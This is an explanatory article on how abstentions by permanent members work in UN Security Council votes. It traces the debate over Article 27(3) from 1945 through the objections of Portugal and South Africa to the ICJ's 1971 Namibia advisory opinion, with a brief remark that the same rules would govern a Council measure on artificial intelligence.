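# Abstention by permanent members of the UN Security Council: the 1971 Namibia opinion and its use for AI enforcement

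## How the Security Council votes, and what an abstention is

The UN Charter of 1945 gives the Security Council, a body of fifteen states, primary responsibility for international peace and security. The Council can order sanctions and authorise the use of force. Five of its members hold permanent seats: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Any of the five can veto a draft resolution on a matter of substance by voting against it, however many other members support it. A permanent member may also abstain. The Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members for substantive decisions, but since 1946 the Council's practice has been that an abstention does not block adoption. In 1971 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, endorsed that practice in an advisory opinion on Namibia, which South Africa then occupied.

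A permanent member can abstain to let a measure pass without supporting it. China and Russia did so in March 2011, when the Council authorised force in Libya. The same voting rules would apply to a Council measure on artificial intelligence, such as sanctions on a state that broke an agreed limit, because the Charter has no separate rules for new technologies.

### The seats and the powers

The General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, elects the other ten members for two-year terms. They cannot be re-elected immediately after a term ends. The UN's published text of Article 23 of the Charter still lists "the Republic of China" and the Soviet Union among the five permanent members. The People's Republic of China has held the Chinese seat since 1971, and Russia took over the Soviet one.

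The two Charter chapters that matter for voting are Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, and Chapter VII, which covers coercive measures, such as sanctions or authorised force, in response to a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Under Article 25, all UN members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions, including states that had no seat when the Council voted and permanent members that abstained. For example, if China abstained in the vote on an arms embargo, it still could not lawfully ship weapons in violation of the embargo.

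### Procedural decisions

Each member has one vote. Under Article 27, decisions on "procedural matters" need the votes of any nine members. The veto applies only to decisions on other matters.

The Charter does not define "procedural". *Article 27*, a United Nations study of voting practice, lists the kinds of decision that members have accepted as procedural without objection: putting an item on the agenda, setting the order of items, suspending or adjourning a meeting, and inviting someone to take part. It classifies other decisions by the result of the vote. If a proposal had enough votes in favour but a permanent member voted against it, adoption shows that the Council regarded the matter as procedural, and rejection shows that it did not.

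Procedural votes can decide whether the Council meets to discuss a dispute. On 31 January 2022 the United States wanted a public meeting about Russian troops massing at Ukraine's border, and Russia demanded a vote on the agenda. Ten members voted in favour, China and Russia voted against, and three abstained, so the meeting went ahead. Sievers and Daws (2025), in *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000*, an update to their handbook on Council procedure, count 32 procedural votes from the start of the century to August 2025, nineteen about adopting an agenda.

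Council members have disagreed about whether a question is procedural or substantive. In September 1959 three Western members proposed a sub-committee to look into events in Laos. The Soviet Union argued that this was an investigation, and therefore a substantive matter that it could veto. The Council voted ten to one that the question was procedural, then ten to one to set up the sub-committee. The Soviet representative called the resolution illegal. Sanctions and the use of force, however, are clearly substantive. A majority can therefore hold a debate that a permanent member opposes, but it cannot impose a Chapter VII measure over that member's negative vote by calling the question procedural.

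### Article 27(3), clause by clause

The third paragraph of Article 27 governs decisions "on all other matters", meaning everything of substance. In its present wording it has three parts.

A Security Council decision needs "an affirmative vote of nine members" out of fifteen, however many are absent or abstain, so a draft with eight votes in favour and none against fails. Many assemblies instead require a majority of those voting, which means that abstentions reduce the number of votes needed.

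The nine votes must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". This phrase is the only basis for the veto, although the article does not use the word "veto". All sides agree that if a permanent member votes against a draft, it has not concurred and the draft fails.

The voting rule has a proviso that in decisions under Chapter VI, and under Article 52(3) on settling local disputes through regional bodies, "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting". The proviso does not cover Chapter VII, so a permanent member may vote on, and veto, sanctions against itself.

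### A vote against, and four ways of not voting

Council members normally vote by show of hands. The president asks for those in favour, those against and those abstaining, then announces the result. A United Nations (2026) transcript records one such vote in a few sentences.

Two votes on Western Sahara show how much can depend on whether a permanent member abstains or votes against a draft. Morocco controls most of the territory, and the Polisario Front wants independence for it. In October 2025 the United States proposed a resolution that renewed the UN mission there for a year and took Morocco's autonomy plan as the basis for talks. Russia's representative called it unbalanced but abstained, saying that Russia had "decided not to block" it. The resolution passed with eleven votes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2797 (2025)* (2025). A year later the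 United States proposed a draft that went much further in Morocco's favour and would have ended the mission in April 2027. It also received eleven votes, according to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026), but it failed because Russia voted against it.

Russia's abstention in 2025 was voluntary, because the Charter left it free to vote for or against. An obligatory abstention is legally different, because the proviso requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting on decisions under Chapter VI. States widely accepted from the outset that an obligatory abstention does not block a resolution. Otherwise, a permanent member would defeat a draft by doing what the Charter required. Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council, notes in *Living with the Veto* (2026) that members have rarely observed this duty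 since 1960.

In non-participation, a delegation is in the room but does not indicate a vote in favour, a vote against or an abstention, as Sievers and Daws (2024) explain in *Algeria's non-participation in 2024 Western Sahara vote is first such case*. The Charter neither provides for this nor rules it out. Algeria did it in the Western Sahara vote of 2025, and the United Nations (2025) voting record shows three abstentions and, separately, one member not voting. Some members have meant it as a protest. Others have used it when they were unsure whether the duty to abstain applied to them, and a permanent member can use it to signal firm opposition without a veto. The People's Republic of China used it by far the most, in 73 votes in the ten years after it took over China's seat. The last permanent member to use it was France, in 1999, over the UN's oil-for-food programme in Iraq. Like an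 abstention, non-participation by a permanent member does not stop a resolution.

A member is absent when nobody from its delegation is at the meeting. This should be rare, because Article 28 requires every member to have a representative at the seat of the UN at all times. An earlier volume of the United Nations' *Article 27* study treats absence as a separate legal question from abstention. A member that abstains is present and could have voted no, while an absent member had no such opportunity. *The Procedure of the UN Security Council* notes that when the Council devised a written procedure for voting by letter, a member that failed to reply within 24 hours also counted as absent.

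The official label does not always show the legal reason behind it. In June 1960 the Council considered Argentina's complaint that Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi fugitive, had been taken from its territory to Israel. Argentina was then an elected member, and its representative cited the proviso and did not take part in the vote. The record lists Argentina as present and not voting, although this looks like a textbook obligatory abstention.

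### Working the numbers

Diplomats write a result as three figures: in favour, against, abstaining. Some invented tallies show how the two conditions in Article 27(3) work together.

Under the Council's practice, a draft that gets 9-0-6 (for, against, abstaining) passes even if two of the abstainers are permanent members, because it has the nine votes it needs and no permanent member has voted against it. A draft that gets 14-1-0 fails if the one vote against comes from a permanent member. A draft that gets 8-0-7 also fails, without any veto, because it is one vote short.

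For an elected member, voting against a draft has the same effect on the result as abstaining, because either way the draft has one fewer vote towards the nine it needs. A draft could pass with nine votes in favour and six against if all six came from elected members. A permanent member can veto a non-procedural draft by voting against it, but not by abstaining.

A permanent member's vote against a draft therefore counts as a veto only if the draft would otherwise have passed. In December 2014 a Jordanian draft setting a deadline for ending the Israeli occupation got eight votes in favour, with the United States and Australia against and five members abstaining. Sievers and Daws (2015) point out in *Draft resolution on Palestine receives only eight affirmative votes* that the American vote was not a veto, because the draft would have failed without it. The same thing happened in October 2026,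 minutes after Russia's veto on Western Sahara. Russia's own draft, a plain one-year extension of the mission, got three votes in favour and one against, with eleven abstentions. The United States voted against it but, as Lederer (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, did not need its veto. A permanent member with enough support on the Council can often defeat a text this way without adding to the veto statistics.

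The Council has also adopted a resolution with nine votes in favour and six abstentions. On 13 July 2018 it voted on an arms embargo against South Sudan, where a civil war had broken out in 2013. The UN library's entry for the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2428 (2018)* (2018) gives the result as 9-0-6. Côte d'Ivoire, France, Kuwait, the Netherlands, Peru, Poland, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States voted in favour, according to a United Nations summary. Bolivia, China, Equatorial Guinea, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan and Russia abstained. Australia had raised the idea of an embargo as early as May 2014, according to Security Council Report's *September 2018 Monthly Forecast* (2018), but for four years the proposal lacked the support to pass. If Peru or Kuwait had also abstained in 2018, the result would have been 8-0-7 and the embargo would have failed.

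The Council adopted a full Chapter VII measure by this minimum margin. It required all UN members, including China and Russia, to stop arms reaching South Sudan from or through their territory. The Council renewed the sanctions on 29 May 2026, again by 9-0-6 with China and Russia abstaining, though the elected members had all changed in the meantime. Both countries used their explanation of vote, the statement a member may make before or after voting, to criticize the sanctions they had allowed to pass. The United Nations' *Security Council Renews Sanctions on South Sudan for One Year* (2026) reports that Russia's representative objected that the sanctions hampered the peace process, and China's that the embargo had limited the government's capacity to protect civilians.

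### What changed in 1965

The Council began with eleven members, and a decision needed seven votes. Britain and China had wanted a two-thirds majority, while the United States and the Soviet Union had wanted a simple majority. Britain objected that under a simple majority of six, the five permanent members would need only one more vote, leaving the elected members very little say. The United States then suggested seven as a compromise.

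In December 1963 the General Assembly adopted amendments that enlarged the Council to fifteen members and raised the number of affirmative votes required for a decision to nine. The amendments came into force on 31 August 1965, and the larger Council began work in January 1966.

| | Before the change | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 11 | 15 |
| Elected members | 6 | 10 |
| Votes needed | 7 | 9 |
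| Elected members needed if all five permanent members vote yes | 2 | 4 |
| Permanent members needed if all elected members vote yes | 1 | 0 |

Only the last row has legal consequences. When the Council had six elected members and a decision needed seven votes, at least one permanent member had to vote in favour, so a draft failed if all five abstained. The ten elected members can now supply the required nine votes with one to spare. In 1966, after the Council had adopted a resolution on Southern Rhodesia with two permanent members abstaining, Portugal complained that five joint abstentions would no longer stop a decision, as they once would have. *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) reports that in 1973 the Council adopted a resolution for which no permanent member had voted.

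The amendment replaced "seven" with "nine" in the third paragraph of Article 27 and left the rest of the paragraph unchanged. When the Council had eleven members, every substantive resolution it adopted included the vote of at least one permanent member. Today nine elected members can supply all the votes needed, but the paragraph still requires that the nine include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". This raises the question of whether a permanent member that abstains has concurred.

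## The case that an abstaining permanent member has not concurred

A lawyer who knew only the text of Article 27(3), and not the Council's practice, would probably say that an abstaining permanent member has not concurred. Hans Kelsen, one of the best-known legal theorists of the twentieth century, said so in 1946. Portugal and South Africa adopted the same reading twenty years later, when the Council had begun to act against their interests, and South Africa argued for it before the International Court of Justice in 1970.

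### The wording

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires an affirmative vote of nine members "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". The nine affirmative votes can include a permanent member's vote only if that member voted in favour, and a member that abstains has not cast a vote. South Africa argued in its written statement to the International Court of Justice in *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* that "an abstention does not amount to a concurring vote".

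Article 18, by contrast, counts majorities in the General Assembly only among members "present and voting", so a member that abstains is not counted. The drafters could have used the same wording for the Security Council but did not.

The English text of Article 27 is slightly ambiguous. "The permanent members" might mean only those that take part in the vote, since Articles 108 and 109, on amending the Charter, refer to "all" the permanent members and Article 27 does not. Kelsen raised this possibility in his 1951 book on the Charter but withdrew it in a supplement because of the French text, which has equal authority. The French requires an affirmative vote *dans lequel sont comprises les voix de tous les membres permanents* (which includes the votes of all the permanent members). The Spanish, Russian and Chinese texts also have the word "all".

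### What the great powers said in 1945

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed on the voting formula at Yalta in February 1945. When the other states met them at San Francisco that spring to finish the Charter, many disliked the veto and wanted to know how far it extended. On 22 May a sub-committee sent a questionnaire to those three governments and China, the four sponsors of the conference. The sub-committee asked, among other things, whether a permanent member's abstention would block a decision as a negative vote would.

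The four governments replied on 7 June with a general statement, which France joined, that left that question unanswered but explained why they wanted unanimity. In the statement, which the United Nations study of Article 27 reprints, they argued that permanent members could not be expected to take on a duty to act for peace and security under a decision in which they had not concurred. They added that even an investigation might start a "chain of events" that ended in enforcement. The head of the American delegation told his President that the five would use their power "only in agreement with each other and not in disagreement". Those who read Article 27 strictly believe the rule is meant to prevent any great power from being committed to enforcement it had not agreed to. That purpose does not settle whether an abstaining permanent member has concurred, though, since it could have voted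 no and chose not to.

The five had a private answer to the sub-committee's question. Yuen-li Liang, a member of the Chinese delegation who later headed a legal department at the UN, wrote in 1947 that they had taken "a strict view" and agreed that all five must vote in favour. According to a second account, a committee of experts from the five governments decided that a permanent member's absence or deliberate abstention would block a decision unless that member was a party to the dispute.

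South Africa credited the second account to Judge Wellington Koo, who had been a Chinese delegate in 1945. But the book it quoted was by Wellington Koo Jr., as South Africa's own earlier footnote shows, and Liang's *Abstention and Absence of a Permanent Member* (1950) describes the account only as "an unofficial report". Liang's own recollection is better, and it is good evidence of what the great powers wanted. But he added that the five did not tell the other delegations what they had agreed, so it is much weaker evidence of what the other signatories thought they were accepting.

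Canada proposed an amendment so that a permanent member's absence would not count as a negative vote. A delegate who supported it thought a permanent member in a small minority would be more likely to abstain than to vote against. Canada reluctantly withdrew the amendment at the Soviet delegate's request. If everyone had believed that a decision could pass without a permanent member's vote, Canada would hardly have needed the amendment, and the Soviet Union would have had little reason to resist it.

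Officials described the rule in the same strict terms when they presented the Charter in their own countries. Edward Stettinius, who had led the American delegation, told a Senate committee that the seven votes then required had to include "all five of the permanent members". Tom Connally, the committee's chairman, said that the only exception was for a permanent member that was a party to the dispute. An official British commentary of 1945 said that enforcement action always required the complete unanimity of the great powers. These were general explanations of the veto, and none discussed a member that abstained by choice.

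### Early commentators and objectors

Kelsen's 1946 article in the *Harvard Law Review* is the clearest early statement of the strict reading. He wrote that the Charter's wording "hardly allows an interpretation other than" that the Council can take no valid decision of substance if a permanent member is absent or abstains. His one exception was a member that the Charter itself obliges to abstain. Leland Goodrich and Edvard Hambro took the same position without qualification in the first edition of their commentary on the Charter, also in 1946. In the second edition, in 1949, they reported only that the Council did not count abstentions as negative votes, as Liang observed. The Charter's wording had not changed in between, but the Council had continued to adopt resolutions when permanent members abstained.

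Other writers kept to the strict reading for longer. Norman Padelford repeated it in 1948, and in 1950 the Danish jurist Alf Ross still read the article as requiring affirmative votes from all the permanent members. In 1951 Leo Gross, an American international lawyer, found "scarcely any room for doubt" that it required them.

Some governments agreed. Late in 1946 the Soviet representative told an Assembly committee that an abstention by permanent members "was equal to invoking the unanimity rule". The sharpest dispute came in March 1949, when the Council voted 9 to 1, with Britain abstaining, to recommend Israel for UN membership. The Council's president, from Cuba, declared the recommendation adopted, citing a principle the Council had established. Some elected members replied that the Council could not establish principles that modified the Charter. José Arce of Argentina repeatedly called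 a permanent member's abstention a "hidden veto" and said that treating it as anything else amended the Charter.

Two months later Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, representing Pakistan, told an Assembly committee that it had no valid recommendation before it. He argued that Britain had clearly not concurred, because it had said that its abstention should not be taken as approval. By 1970 Zafrulla Khan was President of the International Court of Justice, and South Africa quoted his speech back to him. It also objected to his sitting in the case. The judges unanimously rejected the objection, according to an editorial note in the Court's *Excerpts from the Written Statements* (1971).

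### The Beira embargo and the protests of 1966

South Africa later conceded that UN members did not appear to have objected to the practice between about 1950 and 1965. Objections resumed over Southern Rhodesia, a British colony whose white minority government had declared independence in November 1965. Oil for the colony came through Beira, a port in Portuguese-ruled Mozambique. On 9 April 1966 the Council adopted resolution 221 under Chapter VII, with France and the Soviet Union abstaining. The resolution called on Britain to stop ships believed to be taking oil to Beira for Southern Rhodesia, by force if necessary, according to the UN's summary of the United Kingdom's *Letter dated 11 April 1966 from the Permanent Representative* (1966), in which Britain reported on what it was doing to carry out the resolution.

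The Portuguese Government wrote to the Secretary-General on 27 April, arguing that because two permanent members had abstained, the Council had not adopted the resolution. It admitted that the Council's practice was otherwise, but called this a doctrine, contrary to the Charter, that members had allowed to develop. It also complained that the resolution violated the freedom of the seas and landlocked countries' right of access to the sea. South Africa reserved its position in a note of 22 June, which gave the two abstentions as one of several grounds on which others had questioned the resolution (quoted in Gross, 1968, *Voting in the Security Council*).

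Both governments stressed that this was the first enforcement action by the enlarged Council of fifteen. The Council of eleven had needed at least one permanent member's vote to adopt any resolution, but that safeguard was already weak. On 6 May 1965 the old Council adopted resolution 202, also on Southern Rhodesia, by 7-0-4. China and the six elected members voted for it, while France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States abstained.

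In the new Council, the elected members could have reached a majority without China. So a state that had accepted the old practice had agreed only that some permanent members could abstain, not that all five could do so while the Council ordered sanctions or authorised force. Of the objections made in 1966, this one is least explained by the interests of the governments that made it. Those interests were considerable, since Portugal ruled the port and South Africa faced growing pressure at the UN over its rule in South West Africa, now Namibia.

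When Portugal pressed for a legal answer, the Secretary-General replied in June that it was not appropriate for the Secretariat to give one. Portugal then wrote to the president of the Council in July, and his reply never appeared as a UN document. Portugal asked the Secretary-General again in February 1967, and he kept to his position.

### Gross's argument

Constantin Stavropoulos, the UN's chief lawyer, defended the practice in an article later in 1967, and Gross answered him in 1968. Gross began with the enlargement, which had left the requirement of concurring votes unchanged. In the debates beforehand, nobody had shown any wish to change the veto or tried to settle what an abstention meant, and Pakistan's delegate had said the amendment concerned only the Council's composition. Gross supposed that states had tacitly agreed to leave "the proverbial Pandora's box locked", so he did not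 read the amendment as approval of the practice. But a defender of the practice can also cite that silence, since the states were amending the very paragraph that contains the requirement and let the practice continue.

Gross then distinguished interpreting a treaty from changing it. States' conduct under a treaty can help to show what an unclear provision means, but using conduct to replace a clear provision is not interpretation. He illustrated the difference by drafting the words that Article 27(3) would need if the practice were law. In one version, the Council would decide by nine votes "without the negative vote of any of the permanent members". In the other, the existing sentence would stay, with a proviso that "abstention shall not be construed as a negative vote". States ratified neither version. The practice could therefore be lawful only if it had modified the Charter, and its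 defenders had to show how it had done so.

It is hard to show that the Council's practice modified the Charter. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafted the rules on treaties, held in 1966 that practice could modify a treaty only if it established the agreement of "the parties as a whole". Stavropoulos relied mainly on the practice of the Council, which then had fifteen members in an organisation of more than a hundred. For this argument, Gross drew on Judge Percy Spender's separate opinion in a 1962 case about UN expenses. Spender had denied that a majority in a UN body could, by repeating a practice, bind states that had not accepted it.

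The Charter also has its own amendment procedure. Under Article 108, two thirds of the Assembly must adopt an amendment and two thirds of the members must ratify it, including all five permanent members. Gross was willing to assume that practice could sometimes modify even a treaty with such a procedure. But the procedure gives every state a vote on the change and a chance to put it before its own parliament, and states get neither when the Council declares a resolution adopted. States had also just used the procedure to amend this same paragraph. Gross also rejected the Soviet jurist Grigory Tunkin's answer to this objection, which was that the practice had become a rule of customary law.

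The last part of the argument concerns the duty to obey under Article 25, which members accepted "in accordance with the present Charter". A state that ratified the Charter promised to obey decisions reached with the concurrence of all five permanent members. If the Council now reaches decisions in another way, the promise may not cover them. South Africa later cited Gross for suggesting that a changed voting procedure could affect the authority of the resolutions.

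If this reasoning is right, a state that never accepted the practice could argue that the 2018 arms embargo on South Sudan did not bind it, because China and Russia abstained, even though the Council was entitled to regard the embargo as adopted. Portugal had gone further and denied that there was any resolution.

### South Africa's written statement

South Africa had governed South West Africa since the end of the First World War under a mandate, an international trust supervised by the League of Nations. The General Assembly declared in 1966 that the mandate had ended, and on 30 January 1970 the Council, in resolution 276, declared South Africa's continued presence illegal. France and Britain abstained. In July the Council asked the Court what the legal consequences were for other states. Britain and the Soviet Union abstained on that request, along with Poland, an elected member.

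South Africa therefore first used the abstentions to challenge the Council's request for an opinion. If a permanent member's abstention blocks a decision, the Council had never validly made the request, and the Court had no power to answer it. South Africa raised the same objection to resolution 276 and the other Council resolutions at issue in the case.

Most of the statement's argument on abstention answers the objection that twenty years of practice had changed the rule. South Africa relied on the Vienna conference on the law of treaties, held in 1968 and 1969. The draft before it had included an article allowing later practice to modify a treaty, but the conference's committee of the whole deleted the article by 53 votes to 15, with 26 abstentions. South Africa also argued that states' silence about the Council's practice did not amount to consent. In its view, many had said nothing because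 the resolutions did them no harm, while others thought the practice was already consistent with the Charter and so could not have intended to change the rule.

This argument is clever, but it creates a problem for South Africa, because if many states sincerely read Article 27 as allowing the practice, their shared reading is evidence of what the article means. South Africa could answer only that the text was too clear for any practice to matter, so its argument about modification came to depend on its argument about the wording.

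South Africa's argument from the 1965 enlargement was stronger. It asked why, if states had agreed on an unwritten change, they had not written it in when they amended the paragraph. It also argued that an informal rule made for a Council of eleven could not carry over to a Council of fifteen, where it would have a different effect, letting a resolution pass with all five permanent members abstaining. On this argument, states would have had to agree to the rule again after 1965, and Portugal and South Africa had objected to it since then.

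In the 1962 expenses case, Judge José Luis Bustamante y Rivero had already taken the opposite view, writing that practice had produced an "unwritten amendment". He thought it could still be repudiated in a particular case, since no permanent member had accepted it without reservation. South Africa replied that he had treated the rule as a private matter among the five permanent members. It argued that every UN member was a party to the Charter and that unanimity also protected small states, which should not have to obey the Council unless all the great powers had positively backed the decision.

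It illustrated this with the history of the International Court of Justice case. Before the vote on resolution 276, Britain's representative said that his government could not support the draft and would "therefore" abstain. The Soviet representative said in July that going to the Court would delay a solution and create illusions, and then abstained as well. It is hard to say that either concurred in any ordinary sense.

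South Africa did not claim that every resolution with such an abstention was void. It accepted that time and acquiescence can cure an initially invalid act, and that this had probably happened to all the affected resolutions from before 1965. This spared the Court from undoing two decades of decisions, but it also made South Africa's own conduct relevant, and South Africa had acted differently in 1950. That summer the Council adopted its resolutions on the war in Korea while the Soviet delegate was staying away, and the Soviet Union disputed their legality. Liang lists 51 states that had declared their support for the June resolutions, or acted on them, by the end of July. The list includes the Union of South Africa, as well as Pakistan and Argentina, which had objected firmly over Israel the year before.

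Kelsen had treated absence and abstention alike, and South Africa itself argued that nine affirmative votes could not include the vote of an absent member. By that test, the Korea resolutions failed as plainly as resolution 276. South Africa could reply that one state's support in an emergency does not amend a treaty, and it had allowed in its statement that states sometimes act only out of expediency. These replies protect its textual argument but do less to support its standing as an objector, because it had supported the Council in 1950 on a basis that it rejected in 1966. Portugal did not have this problem because it joined the UN only in December 1955, but by then the Council had been adopting resolutions on which permanent members abstained for nine years.

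## The case that practice settled the question, and the Court's 1971 opinion

On 29 April 1946, just over three months after the Council first met, the Soviet Union abstained on a resolution about Spain and the Council adopted it anyway. Lawyers who defend the practice rely mainly on what the Council and the rest of the UN did from then on. They treat this conduct as subsequent practice, meaning what states do in applying a treaty after they conclude it, which can be evidence of what the treaty means. In 1971 the International Court of Justice accepted the argument in a three-sentence paragraph.

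### The first abstentions, 1946 to 1949

At first the Council had no agreed rule on abstention. Yuen-li Liang remembered the five permanent members settling on the strict view at San Francisco, but Sievers and Daws report that the members were still privately debating voluntary abstention during and soon after the conference, and sometimes changed their positions.

The vote on Spain came at the Council's 39th meeting. The preamble of *Security Council resolution 4* (1946) records that a UN member had asked the Council to declare that the situation in Spain under General Franco endangered international peace. Australia proposed a sub-committee to investigate. Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, said that a vote against the draft "would make its adoption impossible", so he would abstain. He added that nobody should take this as a precedent on the general question of abstention by permanent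 members. The president then declared the resolution adopted.

Gromyko's abstention made sense only if it let the draft through. He was acting on a reading of Article 27 that he declined to endorse, and by the end of the year a Soviet representative had told an Assembly committee that an abstention amounted to a veto. One vote cast with a disclaimer is poor evidence of an agreed interpretation. The case that practice settled the question depends on how often members repeated the practice and what they said when they did.

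Abstaining also gave the permanent members a way to answer their critics. In December 1946 the General Assembly urged them not to let the veto hold up the Council's work. Faris El-Khouri of Syria, who presided over the Council the following August, said that almost the only result of this appeal had been "abstentions in some cases, which have proved helpful". Constantin Stavropoulos later cited the remark in *The Practice of Voluntary Abstentions by Permanent Members of the Security Council*, his 1967 defence of the practice.

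El-Khouri had already given the most important early ruling on 1 August 1947, his first day in the chair. Dutch troops were fighting the Indonesian Republic, and Australia wanted the Council to call for an immediate ceasefire. The record of the UN Security Council's *172nd and 173rd meetings* (1947) shows that several governments were reluctant. The Netherlands denied that the Council had jurisdiction, Belgium thought the Council should reserve its opinion on the question, and the British representative said the matter was "not as simple as it looks" and that he could not vote straight away.

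That afternoon the British representative announced that he would abstain and did not want this treated as a veto. El-Khouri replied that this was now "jurisprudence in the Security Council". He explained that the concurring votes in the Charter meant the votes of those permanent members "who participate in the voting". No member challenged him, according to Sievers and Daws. He also said that the Council had accepted this interpretation for a long time, although the Spanish vote had taken place only fifteen months earlier.

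El-Khouri offered a debatable reading of the text. Hans Kelsen later considered the same reading and gave it up because of the French text. The Court did not use this reading when it upheld the practice in 1971.

The Council never made its practice on abstention a written rule. According to the United Nations study of Article 27, one permanent member proposed in August 1947 to make the practice a formal rule of procedure. The Council asked its Committee of Experts for recommendations on voting, but the committee made none. The Council kept its May 1946 rule, under which voting follows the relevant articles of the Charter and the Court's Statute.

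The other permanent members abstained too. China abstained on a Kashmir resolution in June 1948, France on an Indonesian one on 24 December, and the United States on a Palestinian one five days later. By the end of 1948 each of the five had abstained on a resolution that the Council adopted. Council presidents from France and Cuba repeated El-Khouri's ruling in May 1948 and March 1949. The Soviet Union had told the Assembly committee the opposite in 1946, but it affirmed the practice in the Council's 1949 debate on Israel.

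The United Nations study counts 64 apparently substantive decisions from 1946 to 1954 on which at least one permanent member chose to abstain. Nineteen concerned Palestine, fifteen Indonesia and ten the conflict between India and Pakistan. The only doubters it mentions were elected members. If the strict reading had been correct, each of those abstentions would have been a veto, and the member that abstained could have claimed it as one.

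That is strong evidence of what the permanent members believed. But they gave up very little by accepting the practice. Each could still block a draft by voting against it, and could now also let one pass without endorsing it. Any loss fell on states outside the five that had relied on the requirement of great-power unanimity to protect them from the Council. The conduct of those states therefore matters more, and most of them could express a view only in the General Assembly.

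### Stavropoulos's article

Portugal's protest over the Beira embargo in 1966 led the UN's lawyers to assemble the evidence. Portugal asked for a legal answer, and the Secretary-General replied that only the Council could interpret the Charter authoritatively on this point. According to a later volume of the United Nations study, he added that his Office of Legal Affairs had prepared a detailed study whose conclusions did not support Portugal's position. Stavropoulos, the UN's Legal Counsel, published his article in 1967.

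Stavropoulos listed 87 resolutions on which one or more permanent members had abstained, from the resolution on Spain in April 1946 to the sanctions on Southern Rhodesia in December 1966, along with eight decisions that were not resolutions. The list covers more than a third of the 232 resolutions the Council had adopted by then, including 23 of the 29 adopted in 1948. The United Nations study gives higher figures, partly because it counts votes on some single paragraphs separately. Stavropoulos warned that people could disagree about which decisions were procedural, and so about the exact total, but no plausible reclassification would make the practice rare.

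He also pointed to drafts that had failed for lack of votes while a permanent member abstained. Presidents announced these as abstentions, never as vetoes. He found no discussion of the effect of voluntary abstention in the UN's published digests of Council practice after 1949.

Stavropoulos named 23 agenda items on which the Council had used the practice, including atomic energy, the Corfu Channel, Cyprus, the Dominican Republic, the admission of new members, Portugal's African territories and "race conflict in South Africa". The Council had therefore already used the practice in cases about Portugal and South Africa, the two governments that objected to it in 1966.

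Stavropoulos's best evidence concerns the General Assembly, because the Assembly had to decide whether to treat these resolutions as valid. Under the Charter, the Assembly can admit a new member only on the Council's recommendation. When Pakistan challenged the recommendation of Israel in 1949, Terence Shone of Britain replied that his government had followed the Council's established practice and abstained to let the Council act. Most representatives agreed with him, and the Assembly admitted Israel that May.

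Few other episodes show member states hearing the objection and then acting against it. But the vote was mainly about Israel, and governments that wanted Israel admitted had little reason to examine Article 27 closely. The later admissions strengthen the evidence because the politics differed each time. A permanent member abstained on the recommendations to admit Indonesia in 1950, Mauritania and Mongolia in 1961, and Algeria in 1962, and the Assembly admitted all four.

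Portugal's 1966 protest relied on an argument that would have invalidated the resolution recommending its own admission to the UN. In December 1955 the Council settled a long deadlock by recommending sixteen applicants in a single resolution. It first voted on each applicant separately, and the vote on Portugal was unanimous, but two permanent members abstained when the president put the whole resolution to the vote. Stavropoulos pointed out that if those abstentions had been vetoes, the resolution would have failed and the unanimous votes within it would have had no effect.

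The Assembly also relied on such resolutions when it set the terms on which Liechtenstein, San Marino and Japan could join the Court's Statute. In July 1960 the Council started the UN operation in the Congo with permanent members abstaining, and the Assembly voted money for it. In 1964 the Council created the Cyprus force, with an abstention on the paragraph of the resolution that established the force.

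Appropriating funds and seating delegations are better evidence of acceptance than silence. They also answer part of Leo Gross's criticism of relying on the Council's practice, because every UN member sits in the Assembly. Gross could still reply that a state that pays for a peacekeeping force has not necessarily agreed to a new rule on voting. Some states may have thought the Charter already allowed the practice, and others may not have thought about it.

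The amount of Council business at stake supports the argument less than it might seem to. If every abstention had counted as a veto, the membership of 21 states would have been in doubt. But South Africa had conceded that the resolutions from before 1965 probably stood, so its case before the Court was about what the Council had done since.

### How the question reached The Hague

The argument reached the Court through a long dispute over South Africa's rule in South West Africa. In July 1966 the Court dismissed a case that Ethiopia and Liberia had brought against South Africa over this rule, holding that neither had a sufficient legal interest of its own. That October the General Assembly ended South Africa's mandate and placed the territory under the UN's direct responsibility, but South Africa stayed.

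The Council adopted resolution 276, on the illegality of South Africa's presence in Namibia, by 13 votes to none, with France and Britain abstaining. The resolution led to a sub-committee on what to do next, and Finland suggested asking the Court for an advisory opinion. The Council did so on 29 July 1970 in resolution 284, by 12 votes to none, with Britain, the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Both resolutions had far more than the nine votes they needed, so the only possible defect in the voting was that two permanent members had abstained each time.

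Britain's reason for abstaining on the second vote helps in judging the Court's reasoning. Judge Charles Onyeama of Nigeria quoted it in his *Separate Opinion*. Britain had been willing to consider asking the Court if the question covered the status of the territory as a whole, but its representative said that the question before the Council "does not appear to do this". France had similar doubts about the question and called its language "imperfect", but voted in favour.

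Nepal's representative had said during the debate he expected the Court not to examine whether the UN's resolutions were valid. South Africa made that question hard to avoid by arguing that the abstentions had invalidated the Council's request for the opinion.

Twelve states sent written statements or letters, and the Court held 23 public sittings between 8 February and 17 March 1971. Stavropoulos, who had written the fullest defence of the practice, appeared for the Secretary-General. Britain and the Soviet Union, whose abstentions were said to have defeated the request, sent no written statements and did not speak at the hearings, so neither told the Court that it had meant to defeat the request.

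### Paragraph 20: the presumption of validity

The International Court of Justice gave its opinion on 21 June 1971 and dealt with South Africa's objections first. In paragraph 20 it said that a resolution "must" be presumed to have been validly adopted if a properly constituted UN body passed it in accordance with that body's rules of procedure and the body's president declared that it had done so.

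Under this presumption, a state that disputes a resolution has to show what was wrong with the vote. Until it does, everyone else may rely on the president's announcement. The rule is sensible because the UN's members have to act on its decisions quickly. The Council's president had declared resolution 284 adopted, so South Africa started at a disadvantage.

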